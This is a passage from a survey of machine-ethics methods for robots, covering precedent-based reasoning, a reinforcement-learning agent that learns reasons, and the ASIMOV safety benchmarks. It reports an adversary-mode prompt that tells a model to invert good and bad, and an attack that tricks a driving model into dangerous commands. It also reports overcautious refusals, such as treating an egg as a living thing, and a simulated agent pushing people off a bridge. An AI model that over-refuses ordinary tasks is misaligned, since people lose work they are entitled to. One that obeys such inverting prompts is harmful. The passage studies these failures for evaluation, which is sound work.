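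That claim is often false. Case-based reasoning depends on similar problems having similar solutions, which Schack calls problem-solution regularity, but a small change can reverse a moral verdict. The invented robot gives false encouragement at (3,3) because that is the verdict in the case one step below, and (3,3) counts as one of the 14 situations with a single verdict. But the step from risk 2 to risk 3 could be what makes the lie unacceptable. Even cases with identical descriptions can need opposite responses. In the Andersons' medication dilemma, a patient who said no and a patient who stayed silent had the same scores but needed opposite responses. If both cases were in the case base, leave-one-out testing could reveal the clash, because each case would be assigned the other's verdict, but random sampling would count their shared description as covered.

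Ordinary maintenance methods may then make matters worse. Cummins (2013), in *Combining and Choosing Case Base Maintenance Algorithms*, explains that designers delete "noisy" cases as well as redundant ones, because outdated or wrongly labelled cases can lower accuracy. Suppose one ethicist rules at (2,4) that the robot must tell the truth, although the ruling in both neighbouring cases is to encourage. A program that looks for cases whose rulings differ from their neighbours' would treat this one as noise and delete it. Footprint deletion would keep it until last because it is pivotal, meaning that no other case solves it. The ruling could be a mistake, a minority opinion or the only sign of an important exception, and only a person can find out which.

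A high competence estimate would not settle the matter even in ordinary applications. Marquer, Badra and colleagues (2023), in *Less is Better*, know of no theoretical guarantee that links a case base's estimated competence to how well the program performs. They measure competence against a separate reference set of problems with known answers, and they define a case's contribution as the competence that would be lost by deleting it:

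$$\text{Contribution}(c)=\text{Competence}(C,T)-\text{Competence}(C\setminus\{c\},T)$$

Here *T* is the reference set. The contribution can be negative, and they found that a single case may help in one region and do harm in another.

This approach suits ethics better than using the stored cases as their own test. Ethicists who had not supplied the case base could judge a few dozen situations spread over the whole grid, with extra ones where the risk is high. Testing the invented robot on five situations in the top row would be enough to show that it has no answer there, and testing it on (3,3) could show that it has a wrong one. The approach requires another round of human judgement, and the reference set would still miss any feature that its authors left out.

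The studies behind these measures used data on houses, holidays, cars and similar subjects. None of the published evaluations of GenEth, the eldercare Nao, Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated robot or the pill-sorting robot reports coverage sets, reachability sets or a leave-one-out score. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot would be the easiest to measure, because a tester wouldn't need to ask the practitioner anything new. The tester could remove each of the practitioner's stored opinions in turn and check whether the nearest remaining ones reproduce it.

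## Precedent: which new situations earlier decisions already settle

A robot that follows precedent extends an old verdict to a new situation only if every difference leaves the verdict at least as well supported as before. This is the commonsense inference from MedEthEx, and it does not need a similarity threshold. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, Latin for "from the stronger". In 2011 John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, proposed two formal models of how precedents constrain courts. One uses only this rule, and the other also records the judge's reason. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, by van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), develops the simpler model and tests it on data.

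### The a fortiori rule in 64 situations

Suppose a care robot must decide whether to notify a carer that a patient has not taken a dose of medicine. In this invented example, three features count for notifying and three count against:

| For notifying | Against notifying |
|---|---|
| *p1*: missing the dose could cause serious harm | *c1*: the patient has clearly refused it |
| *p2*: the patient has missed earlier doses | *c2*: the patient has asked the robot to keep quiet |
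| *p3*: the family has asked for reports | *c3*: a nurse is due soon |

Each feature is present or absent, which makes 2⁶ = 64 situations. Ethicists decide that the robot should notify the carer when *p1* and *p2* are present and only *c1* counts against it. If *P* stands for the features in favour and *C* for those against, this decision binds a new situation when

$$P_{\text{old}}\subseteq P_{\text{new}}\quad\text{and}\quad C_{\text{new}}\subseteq C_{\text{old}}.$$

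For the precedent to settle a new situation, that situation must have every feature that favoured notifying in the precedent and no feature against notifying that the precedent lacked. Only *p3* and *c1* can vary, so the precedent settles four situations, including its own.

Suppose the ethicists also decide that the robot should notify when *p1* is the only feature for notifying and *c1*, *c2* and *c3* are all against. This settles all 32 situations with a risk of serious harm. In general, with three features on each side, a decision to notify settles $2^{3-p+c}$ situations, where *p* and *c* are the numbers of features for and against in the precedent, so the easiest case, with three features for notifying and none against, settles only itself.

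This is a problem for designers who collect dilemmas on which everyone agrees, because easy cases settle the fewest situations. But some answers to hard questions also settle few. If the ethicists had said "don't notify" when *p1* stood against all three, they would have settled only two situations. For any question put to an empty case base, the number of situations one answer would settle, multiplied by the number the other would settle, is 64. So for an evenly balanced question, such as *p1* against *c1*, either answer settles eight.

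With the right answers, six decisions are enough for the whole space:

| Situation judged | Verdict | Newly settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p1* against *c1*, *c2*, *c3* | Notify | 32 | 32 |
| *p2*, *p3* against *c1* | Don't notify | 16 | 16 |
| *p2* against *c2*, *c3* | Notify | 8 | 8 |
| *p3* against *c2* | Don't notify | 4 | 4 |
| *p3* against *c3* | Notify | 2 | 2 |
| No features present | Don't notify | 2 | 0 |

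After each decision, the robot can list which situations remain open. The number of open situations falls this quickly because the verdicts follow a strict ranking, in which serious harm outweighs everything else, a clear refusal outweighs everything except serious harm, and so on. If the ethicists instead wanted the robot to notify whenever more features favored notifying than opposed it, they would need 35 decisions to settle all 64 situations.

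Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case a *landmark* if the other cases do not already force its verdict. They prove that the landmarks alone settle everything that the full case base settles, so designers can delete the rest without losing coverage. Footprint deletion could not guarantee this, because it measures redundancy only by the stored cases. A finite case base may still leave some situations unsettled, because when a feature is a number with no upper limit, some situation may lie beyond every precedent.

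### Recording the reason

In Horty's *reason model*, a precedent consists of a situation, an outcome and a reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines the reason as a set of features that the judge considers sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side. For the precedent to settle a later situation, that situation must contain the features in the reason, but not necessarily all the features that favoured the winning side.

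If the ethicists who decided *p1* and *p2* against *c1* say that the risk of serious harm (*p1*) was reason enough, a new situation no longer needs to include *p2* for the precedent to apply, and the precedent settles eight situations instead of four. Each feature in favour that they leave out of the reason doubles the number of situations settled. If they cite every feature in favour, the reason model gives the same result as the a fortiori rule.

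To get the extra coverage, people must also say which feature was sufficient for the decision, and they agree on that less readily than on the decision itself. Like Toulmin's commissioners, a group of ethicists might agree to notify, but for different reasons. Features that come in degrees also cause a technical problem. In *Modifying the reason model* (2020), Horty reports that his natural extension of the model to such features turned out to be equivalent to the a fortiori rule, and he proposes a modification that keeps them distinct.

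Following a precedent can also strengthen it. Suppose a later ethicist applies the same reason, *p1*, when both *c1* and *c2* count against notifying. The first precedent did not require this, because *c2* was new. But the decision establishes that *p1* outweighs *c1* and *c2* together, which raises the number of settled situations from eight to 16. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2021) discusses this effect, which Horty and the legal AI researcher Trevor Bench-Capon had noticed in case law, and adds that following a precedent in this way never reverses a verdict fixed by earlier cases. However, a robot should not store its own choices as precedents, because it could then extend its authority without anyone deciding that it should.

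Ilaria Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit want to use the reason model to give machines ethical knowledge. *Normative Reasoning for AI*, by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, summarises a talk Canavotto gave on the project at a 2023 seminar. Courts build up law piecemeal, as many judges each decide the dispute in front of them. The project applies the same practice to machine ethics, so nobody has to write the complete set of rules in advance. Canavotto proposes using it for a robot childminder, where one parent might rule on bedtime and another on sweets. The summary describes a possible design and reports no trial.

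### When precedents contradict each other

A case base is *consistent* if its decisions never force opposite verdicts on the same situation. Suppose one ethicist decides that the robot should notify when *p1* favors notifying and *c1*, *c2* and *c3* oppose it, and another decides that it should not when *p1* and *p2* favor notifying and only *c1* opposes it. The second situation has one more reason to notify and two fewer reasons not to, so the decisions conflict. Together they force both verdicts in eight of the 64 situations.

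*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a legal example of the same kind, in which one precedent requires a ruling for the plaintiff in a new dispute and another requires a ruling for the defendant. A court can often resolve such a clash by following the higher court or the later ruling. Ethicists have no such hierarchy, so they have to resolve it as in GenEth, by changing a verdict or adding a feature.

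Resolving a contradiction between stored cases may take time, and a robot in use still has to act. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto studies a version of the reason model that allows stored cases to conflict, and finds that precedents can still constrain new decisions sensibly. One contradiction therefore need not make the whole case base useless, though a cautious robot would do better to treat the contested situations as unsettled.

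### How far real data obey precedent

Van Woerkom and colleagues measured consistency in the records of 5,873 people assessed by COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending. Each record lists a person's age, sex, number of earlier offences and three other features, and shows whether the person reoffended within two years. When the researchers treated the records as precedents, they found that only 8% were consistent with the rest.

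A few surprising records caused most of the conflicts between the a fortiori rule's predictions and the actual outcomes. One belonged to a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. Under the rule, his case implies that none of the 4,036 people whose records pointed less strongly to reoffending would reoffend, but 1,765 of them did. Another belonged to a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend, and her case implies that almost 5,000 people whose records pointed more strongly to reoffending would do so too.

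Van Woerkom and colleagues point out that these outcomes are facts about behaviour rather than decisions, and they reran the analysis on data that should fit precedent better. They kept only age and earlier offences, and replaced the actual outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule, such as "yes" for anyone with more than three earlier offences. The relabelled data were fully consistent, and six landmarks settled every case that the whole set did. They did not settle every possible case, such as an 80-year-old with six earlier offences, because no one in the data was that old with that many offences.

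Neither result shows how consistent ethicists would be. Unlike reoffending, their verdicts are decisions, but they do not come from a single short rule either. The reoffending data show why a mistaken verdict can do so much damage. Decisions that go against the apparent balance of features settle the most new situations, and they are also the most likely to look like errors.

Consistency also depends on the direction designers assume for each feature, meaning which outcome it favors. Van Woerkom and colleagues raised consistency by up to 36.4% on a dataset of fictional telephone customers by using a different statistical method to choose the directions. A low score may therefore mean that the decisions are erratic or that the designers misjudged a feature's direction.

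### An agent that learns reasons from corrections

Dargasz (2025) built a simulated agent that learns reasons from case-by-case feedback, described in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent uses Horty's logic of reasons, which is related to his models of precedent. A separate reasoning unit determines the agent's obligations, and the agent learns how to carry out those obligations and its task through reinforcement learning, which trains it with rewards.

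The agent must deliver a package across a bridge. People walk about, some fall into the water, and a collision on the bridge may push someone in. The reasoning unit starts with no rules. When the agent does something wrong, a "moral judge" names the obligation it violated and the fact that triggered that obligation, such as "rescue" and "someone is in the water". The agent stores the pair as a rule and ranks it above the rules it was following. If two rules conflict and it has no ranking for them, it follows one at random so that it can still act.

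The obligations then constrain the agent in two ways. A prohibition, such as not pushing anyone off the bridge, activates a "shield" that blocks dangerous moves and lets the agent choose among the rest. A duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, hands control to a neural network trained for that task until the agent completes it.

In the main test, the judge was a program that put rescuing people ahead of not pushing them. The agent learned both rules and the ranking. Over 1,000 runs, it delivered the package every time and rescued someone in all 631 runs in which someone fell in. Its two obligations conflicted in 44 runs, and it pushed someone off the bridge in each.

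Dargasz compared the reason-based agent with one trained on a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. That second agent completed all 874 rescues that arose in its own 1,000 runs and pushed nobody. When someone blocked the bridge, it waited one step until they moved and still reached the drowning person in time. The reason-based agent did not allow for waiting, because its rescue network accepts only one move at each step. If the shield would block that move, the agent registers a conflict, even when a short delay would let it fulfil both obligations. Many or all of the 44 pushes were probably avoidable.

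The comparison does not wholly favour the other agent, because it had learned where people fell in this particular simulation and waited for them there. But the pushes illustrate a familiar problem with missing features. The reasoning unit represents only whether someone is on the bridge and whether someone is in the water, so one correction settles every conflict between the two, however much time remains. Dargasz also started the agent 1,000 times from the same dilemma with random outcomes. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, it completed 761 rescues and pushed someone in 456 runs. With a 30% chance, it completed 413 rescues and pushed someone in 450 runs. Dargasz argues that the ranking remains sound if the judge could not have known these probabilities, but a judge who saw the second set of results might well want to change it.

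The agent also sometimes behaved wrongly even when it identified the right obligation, a failure that testing only its reasoning would have missed. In a version with two bridges, Dargasz trained the agent with a person standing permanently on the left one, then moved the person to the right. The collision-avoidance network had not learned the new position, and the agent pushed the person off in 438 of 1,000 runs without registering a conflict.

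Ranking individual rules also settles more situations than precedent would. Suppose a judge tells the agent that *p1* outweighs *c1* in one case and *c2* in another. Under the a fortiori rule, these decisions settle 12 of the 64 situations and leave open any in which *c1* and *c2* occur together. Dargasz's ranking settles 16, because a higher rule defeats any number of lower ones, although the judge never decided whether *c1* and *c2* together outweigh *p1*. The bridge tests involved only two reasons, so they could not reveal this difference. They also used one judge with fixed opinions, and the published update procedure has no step for handling a second judge who ranks the duties in the opposite order.

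### When a feature changes sides

The a fortiori step assumes that each feature always counts in the same direction, which moral particularists deny. Van Woerkom and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example from earlier legal research, in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go. They write that the model may wrongly impose a constraint when features interact like this. GenEth's lower bounds depend on the same assumption.

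The second decision in the table of six shows how this could hurt a patient. The ethicists ruled that the robot should not notify when the patient has missed earlier doses and clearly refused the current one, even though the family wants reports. If the patient also asks the robot to keep quiet, the precedent still applies, because such a request normally counts against notifying, and the robot does not notify. But someone who keeps missing doses, refuses another and asks for secrecy may be hoarding tablets for an overdose, so in this context the request is a reason to notify.

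Designers can respond by giving the request for secrecy no fixed direction, so that a precedent binds only situations that match it on that feature. The six decisions then settle 46 of the 64 situations instead of all of them, which reduces case coverage from 100% to 72%. The change mainly removes sensible inferences. Of the 18 reopened situations, 12 involve a risk of serious harm and no request for secrecy. The ethicists had decided to notify despite such a request, but the robot can no longer infer that it should notify when there is no request.

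A narrower repair suspends the direction only where it is doubtful. If the request counts against notifying except when a patient has both missed earlier doses and refused this one, only four situations become unsettled again and coverage is 94%. This loses much less coverage, but somebody has to foresee the exception, and particularists doubt that anyone can list all the exceptions in advance. A consistency check helps only after a person has judged one of the four situations and chosen "notify", which contradicts the earlier decision.

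Horty's own work offers two more elaborate replies. In his logic, the priority between two reasons can depend on further reasons, so secrecy could rank differently in different contexts. Dargasz's agent uses the simpler version with fixed priorities. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty defend a version of the reason model with layers between basic features and the final question. The robot could first decide whether a request for secrecy expresses a wish for privacy or signals danger, and then weigh the result. Either approach lets the robot keep more of its inferences, but those situations stay open until people judge more cases to teach it the priorities or the intermediate step.

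### Leaving open situations to a person

Because the method identifies open situations exactly, a robot can refer them to a person and act alone on the rest. Van Woerkom and colleagues mention that other researchers have built the a fortiori model into a system that helps people classify web shops, with a human involved in the decisions. For the medicine robot, the carer could decide each open situation as it arises, and each decision would settle others. Designers can reduce the early interruptions by asking balanced questions beforehand.

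A robot could also fall back on the most similar case when no precedent applies. A Utrecht student thesis, *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, tested combining precedent with similarity and found that the combination made less humanlike decisions than similarity alone. One thesis is weak evidence, but even without it, there is the objection that such a fallback would hide which situations the precedents leave unsettled.

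Handing a decision to a person can cause harmful delay when time is short. Dargasz's random choice is defensible if someone is drowning and nobody can answer, but there is usually time to ask after a missed dose. For urgent situations, people could choose a default action in advance, such as notifying the carer. The robot should record that action as a default so that it does not become a precedent.

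The person who answers will often know something that the robot's features don't record. A carer might say "don't notify" because the doctor stopped the medicine this morning, which none of the six features covers. If that answer were stored as a precedent, the robot would wrongly stay silent in other situations. The robot should ask for the reason along with the answer, and if its features don't cover the reason, the designers should add one that does before they store the case.

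## Adding cases with language models: a case repository and the ASIMOV benchmark

People had to think of every dilemma that GenEth and the pill-sorting robot learned from, which is one reason their case bases are so small. A language model can write thousands of new situations. It can also supply the verdicts, as the pill-sorting group suggested doing with ChatGPT, or turn the situations into rules. Two projects divide this work between models and people very differently. Researchers at the University of Washington proposed a repository of cases in 2023, and Google DeepMind released ASIMOV, a large set of test questions about robot safety, in March 2025.

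### Varying a real question

Feng, Chen and colleagues designed the method in *Case Repositories* for chat systems, not robots. Each case is a question someone might ask a chatbot, and the verdict is a judgment about what kind of reply is appropriate. They use legal advice as their example.

The first step is to collect "seed" cases from online communities. In one case, from a legal-advice forum on Reddit, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users says that the company sells user data and runs advertisements, and asks what its legal strategy should be. Experts then name the *dimensions* of the case, the facts that affect which reply is appropriate. Twenty legal experts did this in six online workshops in August 2023. For the game company they named five, including whether minors play the games and whether the advertisers also collect data. The possible replies ranged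 from a refusal that recommends a professional to a specific answer that cites laws.

The dimensions are features, and asking experts for them in advance is a sensible precaution. If asked which facts should guide the pill-sorting robot, a few pharmacists would almost certainly have named the drug, which the robot's two features leave out.

A language model then writes variants of the seed case along one dimension at a time. Feng and colleagues asked for three variants on the advertisers' data collection. In one the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data separately, and in the last they share it with the company. The published variants also change the question, although the researchers consider the task well constrained because the model only changes details. The owner asked broadly what the legal strategy should include, while all three variants ask about privacy law,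 advertising rules and user consent, which gives the chatbot a hint that the real user did not. If people judged a variant differently from the original, it would be hard to tell whether the advertisers' data collection or the wording was the reason.

Changing one dimension at a time also leaves out most combinations. Three variants on each of five dimensions make 15 cases, but five dimensions with three settings each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A model could easily write all 243, but getting people to judge them would take much more work.

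Feng and colleagues propose that members of the public judge the cases and rewrite unclear variants. They note that a case makes a weak precedent if people don't care about the outcome or if key details are missing. In 2023 they were still working out how to tell when they had enough judgements. Their workshops show that experts can name features of cases and that a model can vary them, but the proposal includes no test of whether the judged cases improve a chatbot's replies.

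A care robot could use the same method, but it may have to detect from its sensors which of the 15 variants it is facing, whereas a chatbot's user types in the relevant facts or can supply them when asked. The method's main advantage is that people, rather than the model, give the verdicts. Machine-made ghost cases need the same precaution.

### How ASIMOV makes its cases

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used language models for more of the work of building the ASIMOV benchmark. ASIMOV tests common-sense limits on what a robot should do, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Each question describes a situation and an instruction, and usually asks whether the instruction is undesirable.

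Some cases start from a still image taken from a video of robots or people doing everyday tasks. Most of these scenes are harmless, so Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro proposes an edit, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes it. Gemini then writes several contexts for the new image, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each. The same instruction can be desirable in one context and undesirable in another. If there is a chainsaw on the table, using it to cut off a table leg may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing away the dishes.

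The injury cases are based on reports collected at about 100 American hospitals. Gemini turned 338,265 reports from 2023 into scenes told by the injured person or a bystander. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline and the instruction is to forget to use the guard. To make the questions harder, a model adds a detail that should flip the right answer. For example, it might add to a scene about mowing a steep slope that the mower has roll-over protection and an excellent grip. This produces pairs of similar situations with opposite verdicts, like those that exposed missing features in GenEth.

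There are also written dilemmas, some of which the model recalled from science fiction. The table shows how much of the material people labelled.

| Material | Contexts or images | Instructions | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited images, for evaluation | 50 | 1,311 | 789 |
| Hand-collected images, for evaluation | 59 | 159 | 0 |
| Injuries, for evaluation | 50 | 319 | 163 |
| Dilemmas, for evaluation | 151 | 484 | 188 |
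| All training material | 513,369 | 2,939,787 | 0 |
| Total | 513,679 | 2,942,060 | 1,140 |

Language models wrote the 2.94 million instructions, and people labelled about one in 2,600 of them. The low proportion is less of a problem because almost all the unlabelled material is for training, and the scores measure agreement with people. But the evaluation itself is quite small, and its labels are clustered, with 789 of the 1,140 concerning no more than 50 images.

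### Turning cases into rules

Gemini writes instructions for each image, along with rules that would prevent the undesirable instructions. For the chainsaw, it wrote "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." Sermanet and colleagues combine such rules into a *constitution*, a list in plain English that goes into the prompt of a model, which then has to judge whether an instruction violates the list. Of several ways to combine the rules, it worked best to go through them one at a time and add a rule only if the list contained nothing similar and the addition caused no ethical conflict.

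In another process, a model amends the rules. It generates a counterexample, a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, then rewrites the rule to allow for it. It repeats this until it finds no more counterexamples. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot surgeon could not make the incision that would save a patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

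GenEth also revises its principle when a new case shows that the principle is wrong, but it requires every revision to fit all the earlier cases. The amendment process doesn't require this. The model looks for a counterexample, rewrites the rule and looks again, so the new wording may give wrong verdicts on cases that the old wording got right.

### Short and long rule sets

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 rule sets, some written by people, by giving them to Gemini 1.5 Pro and measuring how often its verdicts matched human ones. They call this rate *alignment* and measure it in two modes. In normal mode, the model simply answers. In adversary mode, the prompt tells it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to keep strictly to its rules. Any remaining alignment should then come from the rules rather than the model's own judgement.

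| Rule set | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good person" rules, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 rules from images, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
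| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best result, 84.3%, is an average of the two modes. In normal mode, which is closer to everyday use, the model scored 87.7% with the same rules, about four points more than it did without rules. Without rules, the model had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable, so the rules may have helped less than that difference suggests.

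The rise from 68.7% to 80.6% through amendment is also an average, and about two thirds of it comes from adversary mode. Before amendment, these 32 rules did worse in normal mode than having no rules. Amending Asimov's Three Laws, by contrast, reduced alignment in both modes. Because amendment can make alignment worse, designers would need to check each revision against human verdicts.

Short and long rule sets are hard to tell apart by score in normal mode. The three-word rule "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, which Sermanet and colleagues suspect reflects the model more than the rule. With 1,140 labels, sampling error is about two percentage points either way, and probably more because many questions share an image. Choosing the best of 339 rule sets on one set of questions also tends to overstate the winner's score.

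The longer rule sets perform better than the shorter ones in adversary mode. A vague appeal to goodness does little when the model has been told to reverse the meaning of good, but a specific rule such as "stay inside the fence" still works. This helps if someone tampers with the robot's main model, though a real attacker would be unlikely to add a reminder to obey the rules.

The winning set is as long as a short novel, which would slow down every decision. Its length also makes it much harder to review carefully, as Sermanet and colleagues say people should do before using a rule set. A set of 32 rules drawn from science fiction and amended twice averaged 82.3% with about 12,500 characters, and looks like a better choice for people who intend to read the rules.

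### Does volume cover rare situations?

Sermanet and colleagues claim "large-scale coverage" of the "long tail", the many dangerous situations that are each unlikely. They have some evidence that their rules help with cases other than those they were derived from. A short set of rules derived entirely from images raised Gemini's alignment on the injury questions, which came from a different source, from 89.7% to 94.7%. The rules also helped a model from another company, raising the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 93.2%.

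The hospital reports are similarly valuable because they describe accidents that happened, including ones a model might never have generated. But emergency departments record physical injuries. A report may show that a resident fell ill after missing a dose, but it has no diagnosis code for overriding the resident's refusal, lying to them or revealing their secrets to their family. Most of the accidents also happened without a robot, so the reports contain little information about new dangers that robots may bring.

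The images have a more basic problem, because the same model wrote the edits, contexts, instructions and rules and answered most of the test questions. If it doesn't generate a situation, such as a resident secretly saving up tablets for an overdose, that situation will be missing from the images and the rules, and the search for counterexamples won't find it. Another million scenes from the same model might not include it either. The people who vote on the answers can correct a wrong verdict, but only for situations they are shown.

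Model-written instructions can also make the danger too obvious. In one example, a child is watching a recycling robot, and the instruction is to ignore the child and crush the trash. A real user would be more likely to say "crush the trash", and the robot would have to notice the child. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that one can often judge the instructions in the automatic image set without looking at the image. To address this, they collected 59 images by hand and paired them with instructions such as "place finger under this", whose verdict depends on the image.

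That subset is a good but small safeguard, and the published counts list no human labels for it. The other safeguards are human voting on the model-written questions and the use of separate material for writing rules and testing them. Separating the material stops a model from scoring well by memorizing the test questions, but it does not remove gaps that both sets share.

The labels also depend on whom the researchers asked. "Undesirable" is a broader judgement than "dangerous", and Sermanet and colleagues say that it varies with culture and setting. They recommend that anyone who uses such rules collect votes from the people affected. In a live demonstration, their system rejected cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing, a judgement that some people would share but most would find absurd. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult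 supervision, which could suit a hospital ward but would make a home robot nearly useless.

### Smaller sets with more human judgement

The next version, ASIMOV-2.0, is much smaller but has far more human judgement per question. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes 319 written scenarios, 287 short artificial videos and 164 images, each paired with a physical limit of the robot. Models still wrote the material, optionally with a second model criticising the drafts, but five people judged each written scenario and each video.

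One scenario comes from a report about a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The proposed action is to tell the grandmother at once and point to the child. The model has to identify the most likely injury, estimate its severity, and predict how the action would change the risk and how severe the most likely injury would be after the action.

In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the kind of injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. They were less accurate at judging actions, with top scores of 74% on how an action would change the risk and 66% on the severity of injury that would still be likely afterwards. These lower scores matter more for a robot that has to choose between actions, because after recognising poisoning as the danger, it must still decide whether to shout, run for help or take the pill away.

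Accuracy also fell when the models were given a video instead of a written description, by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less. Gemini may understand video better, or it may have had an advantage because Google's software made the videos. Repeating the test with real footage would help distinguish between these explanations.

The models did worst at staying within the limits of a particular robot body. When asked, for example, to point to objects the robot could safely handle or to a safe place to grip one, they broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 further images with worked reasoning, and it broke the limits less often than any of the major models. A modest number of well-chosen cases can evidently close a known gap. But the training images were produced the same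 way as the test images, so the result does not show how the trained model would handle a kind of limit that nobody had listed.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its robot models, credits ASIMOV-2.0 with better coverage of rare injuries because Jindal and colleagues rebalanced the hospital reports by diagnosis, so that rare kinds of injury appear more often. This is clearly better than counting scenes, because a reader can tell what the set is meant to cover. But a diagnosis describes how someone was hurt and leaves out most of the circumstances. A child who swallows a stray pill and a resident who gets a double dose from a robot could both count as poisoning, although the robot should act quite differently in the two cases.

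Jindal and colleagues also discarded written scenarios on which the five raters showed little agreement. Like a case base built only from consensus, the remaining set provides little information about contested questions.

### From saying no to stopping a robot

Refusing an order is a different task from answering questions about danger. *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection* (Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek, 2024) is an early test of refusal. The researchers wrote eight scenarios in which someone gives a robot an improper command. In one, a pharmacist asks the robot to dispense medicine to a patient who has already received it. For each scenario, GPT-4 ranked five possible replies. One reply agreed to the command, and the other four refused it, either without explanation or with different reasons.

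GPT-4 ranked a refusal first in all eight scenarios. A program that ranked the replies at random would have done the same about 17% of the time, since four of the five replies are refusals. GPT-4 also ranked agreement last in seven scenarios and fourth in the other, which is better evidence because it is very unlikely to be luck. Even so, a program that refused every command would have passed, because none of the eight commands was acceptable.

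Wen and colleagues also asked 100 people, 12 or 13 per scenario, what the robot should do. Eighty-one said it should refuse. When asked which information mattered most in explaining a refusal, 64 chose differently from GPT-4, which tended to choose the robot's role, as in "a good teacher will not give their students answers". Still, 80 of the 100 rated GPT-4's reply appropriate or highly appropriate. People seem to care much more about whether the robot refuses than why. Approval ratings alone may therefore miss a robot that refuses for the wrong reason, and such a robot may get the next situation wrong.

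ASIMOV's original questions improved on this design by mixing desirable instructions with undesirable ones, so that refusing everything would lower the score. The system was too cautious in the live demonstration, where it objected to cutting a banana on the grounds that the banana was fragile. Sermanet and colleagues also ran a separate test on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the main model into giving a dangerous command. Some rule sets caught all seven commands, but a system that blocked every command would have done the same.

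The tests have since moved from judging commands to controlling robots. On July 30, 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that directs a robot by calling other software to move it. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model must refuse tasks that break operating limits, stop the robot after a hardware fault or when a person comes too close, hold back tasks the robot probably cannot do, and ask a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

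Asking for help is the most important addition for case-based systems. Precedents reveal only the gaps that a robot's features can express, so testing whether the robot notices an unclear scene can reveal situations it describes badly. People or models still have to write the unclear scenes, so the test misses the same kinds of situations as any other list.

Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that this 2026 model beats its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also says the model stops a humanoid robot when someone approaches and resumes work only once the area is clear. These are the developer's own claims, and they concern physical safety, not dilemmas such as whether to report a refused dose.

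*ARC* (2026), which proposes its own scheme for governing robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because passing it does not establish what a particular robot is allowed to do at a particular site. In a care home, for example, a model may correctly classify a missed dose of heart medicine as dangerous but still lack information about whether the resident has allowed the robot to call the family.

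Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) address questions of authority in *EmbodiedGovBench*. They review other recent benchmarks, including SafeAgentBench for safe planning, AGENTSAFE for hazardous instructions and EARBench for awareness of physical risk, and find that these mostly test whether a robot avoids danger. Their own benchmark tests whether a robot uses only the abilities it has permission to use, recovers safely from failures, gives way promptly when a person intervenes, and keeps a record of who ordered what. It also tests whether the robot still does all this after a software update, which matters for any robot whose designers keep adding cases.

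Most questions in these projects end after one answer. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From bits to atoms*, call for closed-loop tests, in which the robot's action changes what happens next. For example, a resident who snaps at the robot after its first reminder may need a different second one, and a written question about the first reminder cannot test whether the robot would adjust.

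## Situation coverage: testing robots across the situations they may meet

Anyone who lists test situations for a robot needs a way to tell whether the list is varied enough. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) propose a count they call *situation coverage*, which measures how much of a robot's surroundings, such as roads, weather and people, the tests cover. The proposal comes from safety engineers, and its examples are delivery robots and driverless cars, not moral dilemmas. But a care robot poses the same problem, and listing its surroundings may reveal a feature the robot lacks.

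### How a well-tested robot can fail on snow

Alexander and colleagues imagine a courier robot driving through a city in winter and watching for ice. Two cars crash ahead of it, so it picks a path off the road that should let it stop just short of a crowd of children. But the grass is covered in snow, which the robot's software doesn't account for, and the robot slides towards the children with its wheels locked.

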